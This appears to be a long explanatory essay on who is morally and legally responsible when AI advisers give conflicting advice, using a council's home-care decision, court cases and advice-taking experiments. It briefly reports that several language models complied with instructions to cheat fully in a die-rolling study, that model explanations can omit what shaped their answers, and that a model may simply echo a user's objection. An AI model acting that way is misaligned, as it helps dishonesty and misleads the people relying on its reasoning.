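Kempt and Nagel warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) that if the AI system answers first, a doctor can work backwards to a diagnosis that fits its answer. They suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

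Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor and an AI system may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and a doctor who can't see how the system reached its answer can't tell whether it confirms hers. They argue that if disagreement requires a second doctor, so does agreement. Every case would then need one, and the AI system would save no time, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

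Much depends on whether the doctor and the AI system make the same mistakes. Suppose a condition is either present or absent, and each of them is wrong in 10 cases out of 100.

| | Independent mistakes | Often the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| They disagree, so a second doctor decides | 18 | 8 |
| Both wrong, so nobody checks | 1 | 6 |

If the doctor and the AI system make mistakes independently, the rule lets only one of the doctor's ten errors pass unchecked. If both struggle with the same difficult scans, six pass, even though the two seem to agree more often. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement proves nothing by itself. But a hospital could measure how often its doctors and its AI system are wrong together, and use the result to justify relying on their agreement, without needing a second doctor for every patient.

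The rule carries over only partly to a disagreement about values. The director would still benefit from writing down her choice and reasons before she asks a model, and from treating a conflicting answer as a sign that another person should look. But a second doctor helps because a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and training makes doctors better at finding out. A second manager has no similar expertise in how much a rural client's care should count against a town client's. The director should consult someone with a mandate to set that priority, but the council has no obvious person in that role who is as readily available as a second doctor on duty.

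Agreement between the director and the model is also less reassuring for the council than similar agreement is for the hospital. The hospital can discover shared mistakes from what later happens to patients, but the council has no similar way to discover that the director and the model both give rural clients too little weight.

Language models change one part of Kempt and Nagel's argument because they offer reasons and reply to objections. Anthropic's tests showed that these reasons may omit what influenced the answer. That is a serious problem for a diagnosis, which the doctor can't always check herself, but a smaller one for a value judgement, where the director can assess the argument on its merits. She should be more careful about a model that changes its answer when she objects. It may only be repeating her view, so its agreement doesn't show that she was right.

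### How people assign and shift blame

Business leaders disagree about who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. *The Adaptive Advantage*, an October 2026 report from the Wharton School, includes a survey of more than 1,000 of them about serious errors by AI agents. According to *Entrepreneur*, about a quarter blamed the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

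These answers are opinions about who should be blamed, so they don't establish who deserves it. They suggest that many companies have never decided. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese article that draws on Bloomberg's coverage, quotes Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the report, as saying that when he asks senior leaders who is accountable, they most often reply that they have never thought about it. The article also reports that 48% of the managers let AI do work that a person must approve, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act on its own with monitoring or spot checks. So in most cases a person could in principle answer for the result, although an approver may not have looked closely.

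Survey results also depend on which answers are offered. GWI asked British leaders who is responsible when a decision informed by AI goes wrong, and 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee. About twice the share named the vendor in Wharton's survey, but the two surveys covered different people and situations.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an experiment with more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI agent as an "employee", the managers attributed less accountability for errors to individuals (down 9 percentage points) and more to the AI (up 8 points), even though software can't be held accountable. They also caught 18% fewer errors. According to Fortune (2026), Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, thinks people who work with humanlike AI tools are in effect becoming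 lazier.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people behave worse when a machine lets them avoid saying exactly what they want. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it:

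| How people gave instructions | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the machine should report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The result was much the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate and about half did. The researchers' explanation is that a vague instruction makes it morally easier to cheat. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two", and a director who asks for "the most efficient plan" never has to write that a woman who lives alone should lose her evening visit.

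The comparison has limits. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from other people. Vague goals therefore seem to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. The participants were also lying for a few cents, and they delegated the task, whereas the director only takes advice.

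When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though refusing cost them money. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the result suggests that an organisation can lose a check on misconduct by replacing people with AI. A human analyst might object if the director told her to leave the rural waiting times out of a report, and she could later say that she had objected.

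People also delegate slightly more when nobody can see it. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 2,905 people play five economic games, such as dividing a sum of money, in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. Players delegated 38% of decisions when their partner would know and 42% when the partner would not. They had a reason to hide it apart from blame, because people who knew they were dealing with ChatGPT offered less and trusted less, even though a real person still received the money. This cut expected payoffs by 6%, a loss that did not occur when people couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was deciding.

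Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency about AI can reduce welfare. That may be true of a game between strangers, but a public body still has a reason to disclose its use of AI. The daughter can't ask how the director handled three conflicting recommendations if she doesn't know they exist.

In organisations, the person who has to explain a decision is often not the one who made it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a field study of staff in banking, recruitment and biotechnology who had to defend AI decisions they often didn't fully understand. They usually reinterpreted or reframed the AI output, and sometimes hid it, to protect their role and credibility.

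What employees did with AI results depended on whom they had to convince. Recruiters at a consumer goods company, whom the researchers followed from 2018 to 2022, faced questions and criticism from hiring managers and improved the AI results in response. Loan officers at a large German bank, whom they followed from 2019 to 2025, had mostly brief exchanges with customers, and dissatisfied customers often left, so the officers learned little about how to explain the decisions better. A customer may then receive a smooth explanation from an officer who is guessing, which leaves an accountability gap even though the customer is dealing with a person. Harvard Business Review recommends that employers expect staff to challenge AI decisions and reward them for it.

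Holding people accountable can improve decisions, too. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that people relied less uncritically on automated advice when researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Knowing more about AI did not reliably prevent overreliance. In one study of clinical software, people with moderate knowledge overrelied on it more than novices or experts did. This kind of accountability can only help people who have the power to act differently. Without that power, a loan officer can change only how he explains the decision.

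### Who is responsible in the council

The council has a duty to repair the harm, whoever is at fault. It took on the client's care, decided to let AI systems inform it, and is the only party that can restore her evening visit. It also owes the daughter an explanation, and should have named someone in advance who could give one and had the power to suspend the plan. Councillors share the blame if they left the director to decide how much priority the worst-off clients should get, which was the councillors' decision, or if they gave her no time to examine the plans. They are not to blame just because the budget was small.

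The director is answerable for choosing Plan A in every version of the case, because she had the right to decide and had the alternatives in front of her. Whether she is to blame depends on how she handled the conflicting advice. If she found out why the models disagreed, checked the travel times, asked councillors about priorities and recorded her reasons, she isn't to blame for the fall, even though another plan would have prevented the long wait. If she saw the conflict and simply took the answer she liked, she is more to blame than if she had carelessly asked only one model. She deserves the most blame if she kept asking until she got the answer she liked and hid the others. If she warned the council that she couldn't review so many decisions properly and it ignored her, a large part of the blame passes to the council.

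The procurement team didn't choose the plan and usually can't foresee every use of what it buys. It is responsible for what it could find out and control, such as whether anyone tested the models on decisions like these, whether the vendors must announce updates, and what the council promised to pay for if something went wrong. The team is not to blame if it bought the models for drafting letters and the director used them to allocate care without telling anyone, but it is partly to blame if it knew about this use and said nothing about the models' limits.

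The vendors are responsible for defects in their models and for what they led the council to believe, but not for the choice between town and countryside, because they knew nothing about the clients and had no right to decide. The vendor whose model recommended Plan A shares the blame if the model invented the travel times, or if the vendor advertised it for allocating care without testing it for that purpose. A tendency to favour total output isn't necessarily a defect, because some organisations want that, but a vendor that knows of it should tell its customers. The director rejected the advice of the other two vendors' models, so those vendors didn't contribute to this harm. Jerry Caviston of the software company Archive360 similarly says in ITPro's article that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but that an organisation must answer for how it uses the system. Courts and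 regulators might not enforce all of these responsibilities.

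## Who is answerable in law

If the client's daughter asked a lawyer who is liable for the fall, the lawyer would start with the council, because an organisation is normally legally responsible for its decisions, whether people or software produced them. An airline and the American government have both tried to blame a chatbot in legal proceedings, and both lost. The law is less settled on how closely a person must examine AI advice, when the vendor is also liable, and what anyone must do when two AI systems disagree. The main laws on automated decisions in the EU, Britain and California have no rule for such disagreements, so lawyers have to infer one from more general duties.

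### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

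In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to argue that an AI adviser falls outside Article 22 because a person makes the decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

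The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision, reading the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA's software produced the scores automatically, which met the second condition. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU's practical argument for the broad reading was that a narrower one would leave the woman with nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency wouldn't owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

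The ruling therefore follows real authority more than formal authority. It rests on the German court's description of how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so the result could differ where people often depart from a score. A court could treat an AI adviser's recommendations as the decisions if a company's managers dismissed almost everyone it told them to dismiss, but probably wouldn't if they looked into each case and rejected a third of the recommendations. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that Article 22 can now also apply to a company that only supplies a score to others.

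In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a 2025 case about a credit agency, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A language model's account of its reasons may not meet that standard, because it can leave out factors that influenced the answer.

Article 22 has no rule about conflicting systems. If two AI models recommend different hours of care for the same client and an official chooses between them, neither output settles the matter alone. A court would therefore be less likely to find that either one was the decision, though this is an inference from SCHUFA. The client may then lose the protection of Article 22 when she has most reason to ask how the official chose. If the council instead applied a fixed rule, such as always taking the lower number, the process would still be fully automatic and Article 22 would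 probably apply.

Article 22 also protects people only from decisions about themselves. The choice between Plans A, B and C sets a policy for two districts, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover it, but it could cover a later decision to end one client's evening visit. Many trade-offs between efficiency and fairness are policy choices, and data protection law hardly covers them.

An English council has to follow the British version of these rules, which now differs. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let software make most significant decisions about people if it tells them about the decision and lets them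 comment on it, contest it, and get a person to intervene.

That freedom is much narrower for home care, because decisions about care use health data. When a significant decision rests even partly on such data, software may make it on its own only if the client explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

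The Act also defines a decision as "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Parliament chose a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A director who signs a client's care plan in ten seconds had that opportunity, so she would pass the intelligence services' test but probably fail the one that applies to councils.

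Ministers can define meaningful involvement further by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. London councils can also consult LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), which advises that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

None of this requires a council to ask a second AI model or explain why two models disagreed. Presumably, an official who investigates a disagreement is meaningfully involved, and one who picks the first answer on the list is not. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but aren't bound by it, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit.

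### What the deployer must do

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on both the vendor, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended for choosing job applicants, deciding promotions and dismissals, or deciding who gets essential public benefits and services.

Under Article 14, the vendor must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much, especially when it gives recommendations.

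Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the system.

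Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right would cover much AI advice, because the person need only show that the deployer based the decision on the system's output, not that the system decided alone.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models. An amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed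 duties, but it too covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it sooner.

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies and found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. The AI Act is clearer about the reviewer's authority than about the evidence, and it doesn't mention time for the review. The Act's term "support" might include enough time, but a court would have to interpret it that way.

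The vendor of a general chatbot may never have intended it for high-risk decisions. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can itself become the provider and take on the vendor's heavier duties. A German city that used an ordinary chatbot to decide who qualifies for home care could therefore have more legal duties than one that bought a product made for that task.

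The Act requires a second human check only for remote identification by face or other biometric data, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other conflicts between systems, the deployer's duties have to be inferred. The overseer must be free to reject both answers, and the deployer should keep the logs of both systems if both are high-risk. A persistent conflict might also be a reason to suspect that one of them is unsafe. Article 86 may not entitle a client to hear about the answer the council rejected, because the council didn't base its decision on it. If the director kept asking until she got the answer she wanted, the client might receive an accurate explanation of the last answer and never learn about the others.

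California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", deals specifically with dismissal and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions, even if the software only makes recommendations. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

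The employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must get written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports on a separate law for hospitals and clinics, AB 1979, under which AI may advise but may not replace a licensed professional's judgement.

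SB 947 is more practical than a general call for oversight because the reviewer needs evidence, not just a chance to object. But it doesn't define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to claim that AI was one influence among several. It also doesn't settle whether a second AI system can count as corroboration. Suppose one system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker, and another makes the same recommendation from the same attendance records. The second recommendation probably isn't enough, because the listed kinds of evidence all come from the workplace and two models can easily make the same mistake. If the second system recommends against dismissal, the reviewer has an obvious reason to check whether the first is misleading. Both conclusions are inferences from the duty to corroborate.

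### When the vendor is liable

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that the federal employment discrimination laws don't cover a software vendor.

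Judge Rita Lin rejected that reply in July 2024. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), she found that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, because he hadn't sufficiently alleged that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that an agent can itself be liable when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software carries out that function.

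At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, without telling the employers who buy it. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, because they wouldn't know what the tool did. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and Lin interpreted the statutes to close it.

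Her reasoning covers some advice as well as full delegation. She relied on the allegation that the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, instead of mechanically applying the employers' own criteria. Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions and told HR Dive that its customers keep full control. Evidence that recruiters examined the recommendations would strengthen Workday's defence, but the customers' formal control may not help it much if recruiters rarely looked.

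The case continues, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In March 2026 Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. On 22 June she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, but dismissed a claim of racial discrimination and claims about Workday's own hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026). Many of the plaintiffs neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. As Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains, she accepted for now that California law could apply because they allege that Workday designs and runs the screening from its California headquarters. The latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists under 6 July 2026, denied Workday an immediate appeal on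 the age claims.

These rulings also don't cover an employer that uses two vendors' tools and gets conflicting results, so what follows is again inference. Presumably a vendor whose tool recommended an applicant isn't liable for her rejection. An employer would find it harder to defend itself if it kept using the first tool after learning from the second that the first was rejecting far more older applicants.

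It is also uncertain how far the agency theory extends beyond products sold for hiring. Workday sells software for screening applicants, but the vendor of a general chatbot may not know that a manager has asked the chatbot whom to interview, and the vendor's contract may forbid that use. Under OpenAI's consumer terms of use effective from December 2024, users were to check output for accuracy and not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also prohibited using output about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as those on employment, insurance or medical care. An official who pasted a client's details into a personal ChatGPT account to set the client's hours would probably have broken those terms.

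Such terms may protect the vendor from claims by its customer, but not from claims by the client. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 also generally prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury that its negligence causes. But the client would first have to show that the vendor owed her a duty of care, even though it had never heard of her. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. She must still prove a defect, and it is unclear whether recommending Plan A would count as one.

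A deployer usually can't escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, although another page on the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

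Moffatt's case is the closest of these to a dispute between conflicting systems, because the chatbot and the web page contradicted each other. The tribunal saw no reason he should have known which one to trust. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who relied on a company's statement, whereas the council's director relied on a vendor's model. But it suggests that an organisation that gives the public two conflicting answers can't expect people to work out which is right.

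### Company directors who rely on AI

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under section 141(e) of the state's company law, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees or board committees, or on advice from any other person. When they rely on any other person, they must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's "professional or expert competence", and the company must have chosen that person with reasonable care.

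An AI model isn't an officer or an employee, and the word "person" is unlikely to cover software. A director who asks a chatbot directly and follows its answer therefore probably doesn't get this protection, although Delaware's courts don't appear to have settled the question. If a finance chief uses AI to prepare a report, checks it and presents it as her own, directors can probably rely on it as they would on any other report. Their protection would be weaker if they knew she had pasted in the AI's output unread.

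A director without this protection isn't automatically liable. Delaware's courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on adequate information, but they have held directors liable for hasty decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in approving the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement.

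Section 141(e) has no rule for experts who disagree, human or artificial. The requirement of good faith suggests that directors who know of a serious conflict should ask about it, and that those who keep consulting advisers until one approves their plan can't expect protection. This too is an inference. British directors have more general duties under the Companies Act 2006 to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care. They may take advice from software but can't substitute its answer for their own view.

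### Officials must decide for themselves

English public law has a stricter version of this duty. When Parliament gives a decision to one official, that official may take advice but may not let someone else decide. In *Lavender v. Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

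By analogy, a director who always adopted an AI model's recommendation would be acting unlawfully even though she signed every decision. Openly delegating the decision to the model would also be difficult, because the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, but doesn't list software. Officers can still use software as a tool, so much would depend on whether an officer was really making the decision.

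A council also can't leave its equality duties to the vendor. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court understood why, but held that the manufacturer's confidentiality didn't satisfy the force's own duty.

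The clearest judgment on officials who used a chatbot comes from the United States. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending, ran the cancellations. They asked ChatGPT "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked for an answer of fewer than 120 characters. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that they never told the chatbot how they defined DEI. They also put the NEH chairman's signature on the letters cancelling the grants, rather than leaving him to sign them.

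On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no power to make them (McMahon, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination by viewpoint. McMahon replied that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026).

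Much of the case concerned who had authority to decide. By law, the NEH's chairman decides on applications, normally after an expert council makes a recommendation. McMahon noted evidence that chairmen have followed these recommendations more than 90% of the time. A decision-maker can therefore lawfully agree with an adviser that often if the statute provides for the adviser and the decision-maker has the authority to decide. The cancellations failed because people without authority made the decision and the chairman's signature only made it look like his.

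The ruling doesn't make it illegal for an agency to consult ChatGPT, nor does it set a rule for when an AI system and human experts disagree, as they in effect had here. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that panels of specialists typically review proposals before the NEH funds them, whereas DOGE's staff admitted that they hadn't examined the applications. The plaintiffs had also complained that the government cancelled the grants without considering each one, but McMahon ruled on the grounds of free speech, equal protection and lack of authority.

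In England, a duty to investigate conflicting advice would most likely come from the *Tameside* case of 1976, under which a public decision maker must take reasonable steps to obtain the information she needs. If two AI models gave the council different travel times and it checked neither, a court could infer that it had not taken those steps. The court would be much less willing to intervene if the models gave the same times but differed on how much priority rural clients deserve. Judges usually leave that choice to the public body as long as its view is rational and lawful.

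The Care Act 2014 limits that choice in a way that may help the daughter. Under the Act, an English council must meet the needs of adults who qualify for care. It can consider cost when deciding how to meet those needs, but not when deciding whether to meet them. If her mother needed a second visit each day and the council put nothing adequate in its place, ending that visit was unlawful, regardless of what the AI models had recommended or how much larger Plan A's total benefit was.

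The daughter could help her mother ask a court to review the decision, but they would have to act promptly and normally within three months. The council would owe the court a duty of candour, which implies that it should disclose the two recommendations it rejected if they were relevant. A review would usually lead to a new decision rather than compensation. To claim for the broken hip, her mother would have to show that the council owed her a duty of care, that it was negligent, and that the missing visit caused the injury or made it worse. It may be quicker and cheaper to complain to the council and then to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who can recommend that the council restore the visit, apologise and make a payment.

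## How a human decision maker can reconcile conflicting advice

Under English law, the council's director may have to look into conflicting advice, but the law doesn't specify how she should reconcile it. She could follow the majority, trust whichever adviser sounds most confident or keep her own first choice. People in experiments do all three, with mixed results.

### What people do with several advisers

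Psychologists study advice-taking with the judge-advisor experiment. A person (the "judge") answers a question alone, sees one or more advisers' answers and then gives a final answer.

Tsuchiya and Baba ran such an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Without advice, people were right about 64% of the time. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of every prediction.

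Of the participants, 260 saw advice from one, three or five advisers. With three advisers instead of one, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not clearly change on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not detectably better than one on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba infer that small panels work best, but each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points from the larger panels. The other 88 participants saw panels of three with human names, faces and a conversational style, which made no detectable difference to accuracy.

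Agreement among the advisers had a clearer effect than their number. The table shows how often people switched to the majority answer of a five-adviser panel after first disagreeing with it.

| Panel of five | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one adviser dissented, people were less likely to follow the majority on questions about reoffending and dating. They also followed it less on questions about incomes, but that drop could be due to chance. Panels of three had a similar effect. When people were right at first and then faced a wrong majority, they kept their answer 21–42% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60–75% of the time if one adviser dissented.

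Tsuchiya and Baba therefore recommend highlighting minority views. But greater independence didn't always make people more accurate. In the reoffending task, people who had disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel ended up right 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous, but only 37% when one adviser dissented. This may be partly because the advisers agreed on the easier cases. After a three-to-two split, people were no more accurate than before they saw any advice, and on two of the three tasks they were less confident.

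*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of second opinions on people advised by AI. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that classified 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, adding another person's opinion made participants less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model.

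In a third experiment with 336 people, some could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong advice less often without rejecting its correct advice more often, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI.

Some of these second opinions were poor. In one version they matched the AI's answer only 30% of the time, so they were right about at most 11 of the 20 reviews. The median participant in the first experiment spent 176 seconds on 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each. Reading them in full in that time would require about eight times a normal reading speed, so many participants probably had little information except the advice.

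People also treat agreement as evidence when it isn't. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Some saw the AI's overall advice alongside two separate verdicts, one based on photographs and one on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

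When people saw that the two verdicts agreed, they followed 80.0% of right advice, up from 70.8%, but rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect. Both verdicts came from one model, GPT-5.1, so people may respond differently to a conflict between separate advisers.

A conflict can also lower someone's confidence without changing their decision. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. In a money-sharing game, 440 people predicted how much another player had given them. They then saw an estimate that the researchers had set above or below their own and labelled as AI. Their confidence fell, especially among those who rejected the estimate.

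Everyone in the experiment received advice, so some of the fall may have come from answering twice. The conflict was also between a person and one supposed AI system, not between two systems. Soleimanof and Neufeld had already reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2025) that AI advice can lower confidence. They attributed people's reluctance to take such advice mainly to initial overconfidence, and less to distrust of AI.

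People find it hard to judge how much weight each adviser deserves. In two experiments with 89 people and seven artificial advisers of differing quality, University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) found that participants gave their own views too much weight, even when they knew how good they and the adviser were. They fell furthest short of the best possible result with the best advisers. An adviser's stated confidence can also mislead people. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that people accepted confident AI recommendations more often even when these were wrong, and that low stated confidence led them to reject accurate ones.

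All the tasks described in detail here have a right answer, because the defendant either reoffended or didn't, and the other player gave a definite sum. That isn't true of the question of how much priority rural clients deserve, so the finding that three advisers can do better than one applies only to the factual part of the director's decision.

### What agreement proves

Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). If they share all their errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. The middle row of the table assumes that the advisers all give the same answer on a random half of the questions and are independent on the rest.

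| Errors | All three agree | Right when all three agree | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37.0% | 92.7% | 78.4% |
| Shared on half the questions | 68.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Always shared | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

So agreement among these advisers is weaker evidence when they agree more often. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time in both of the first two rows, the same as a single adviser. Voting also reduces accuracy on questions where advisers do worse than guessing. If each is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

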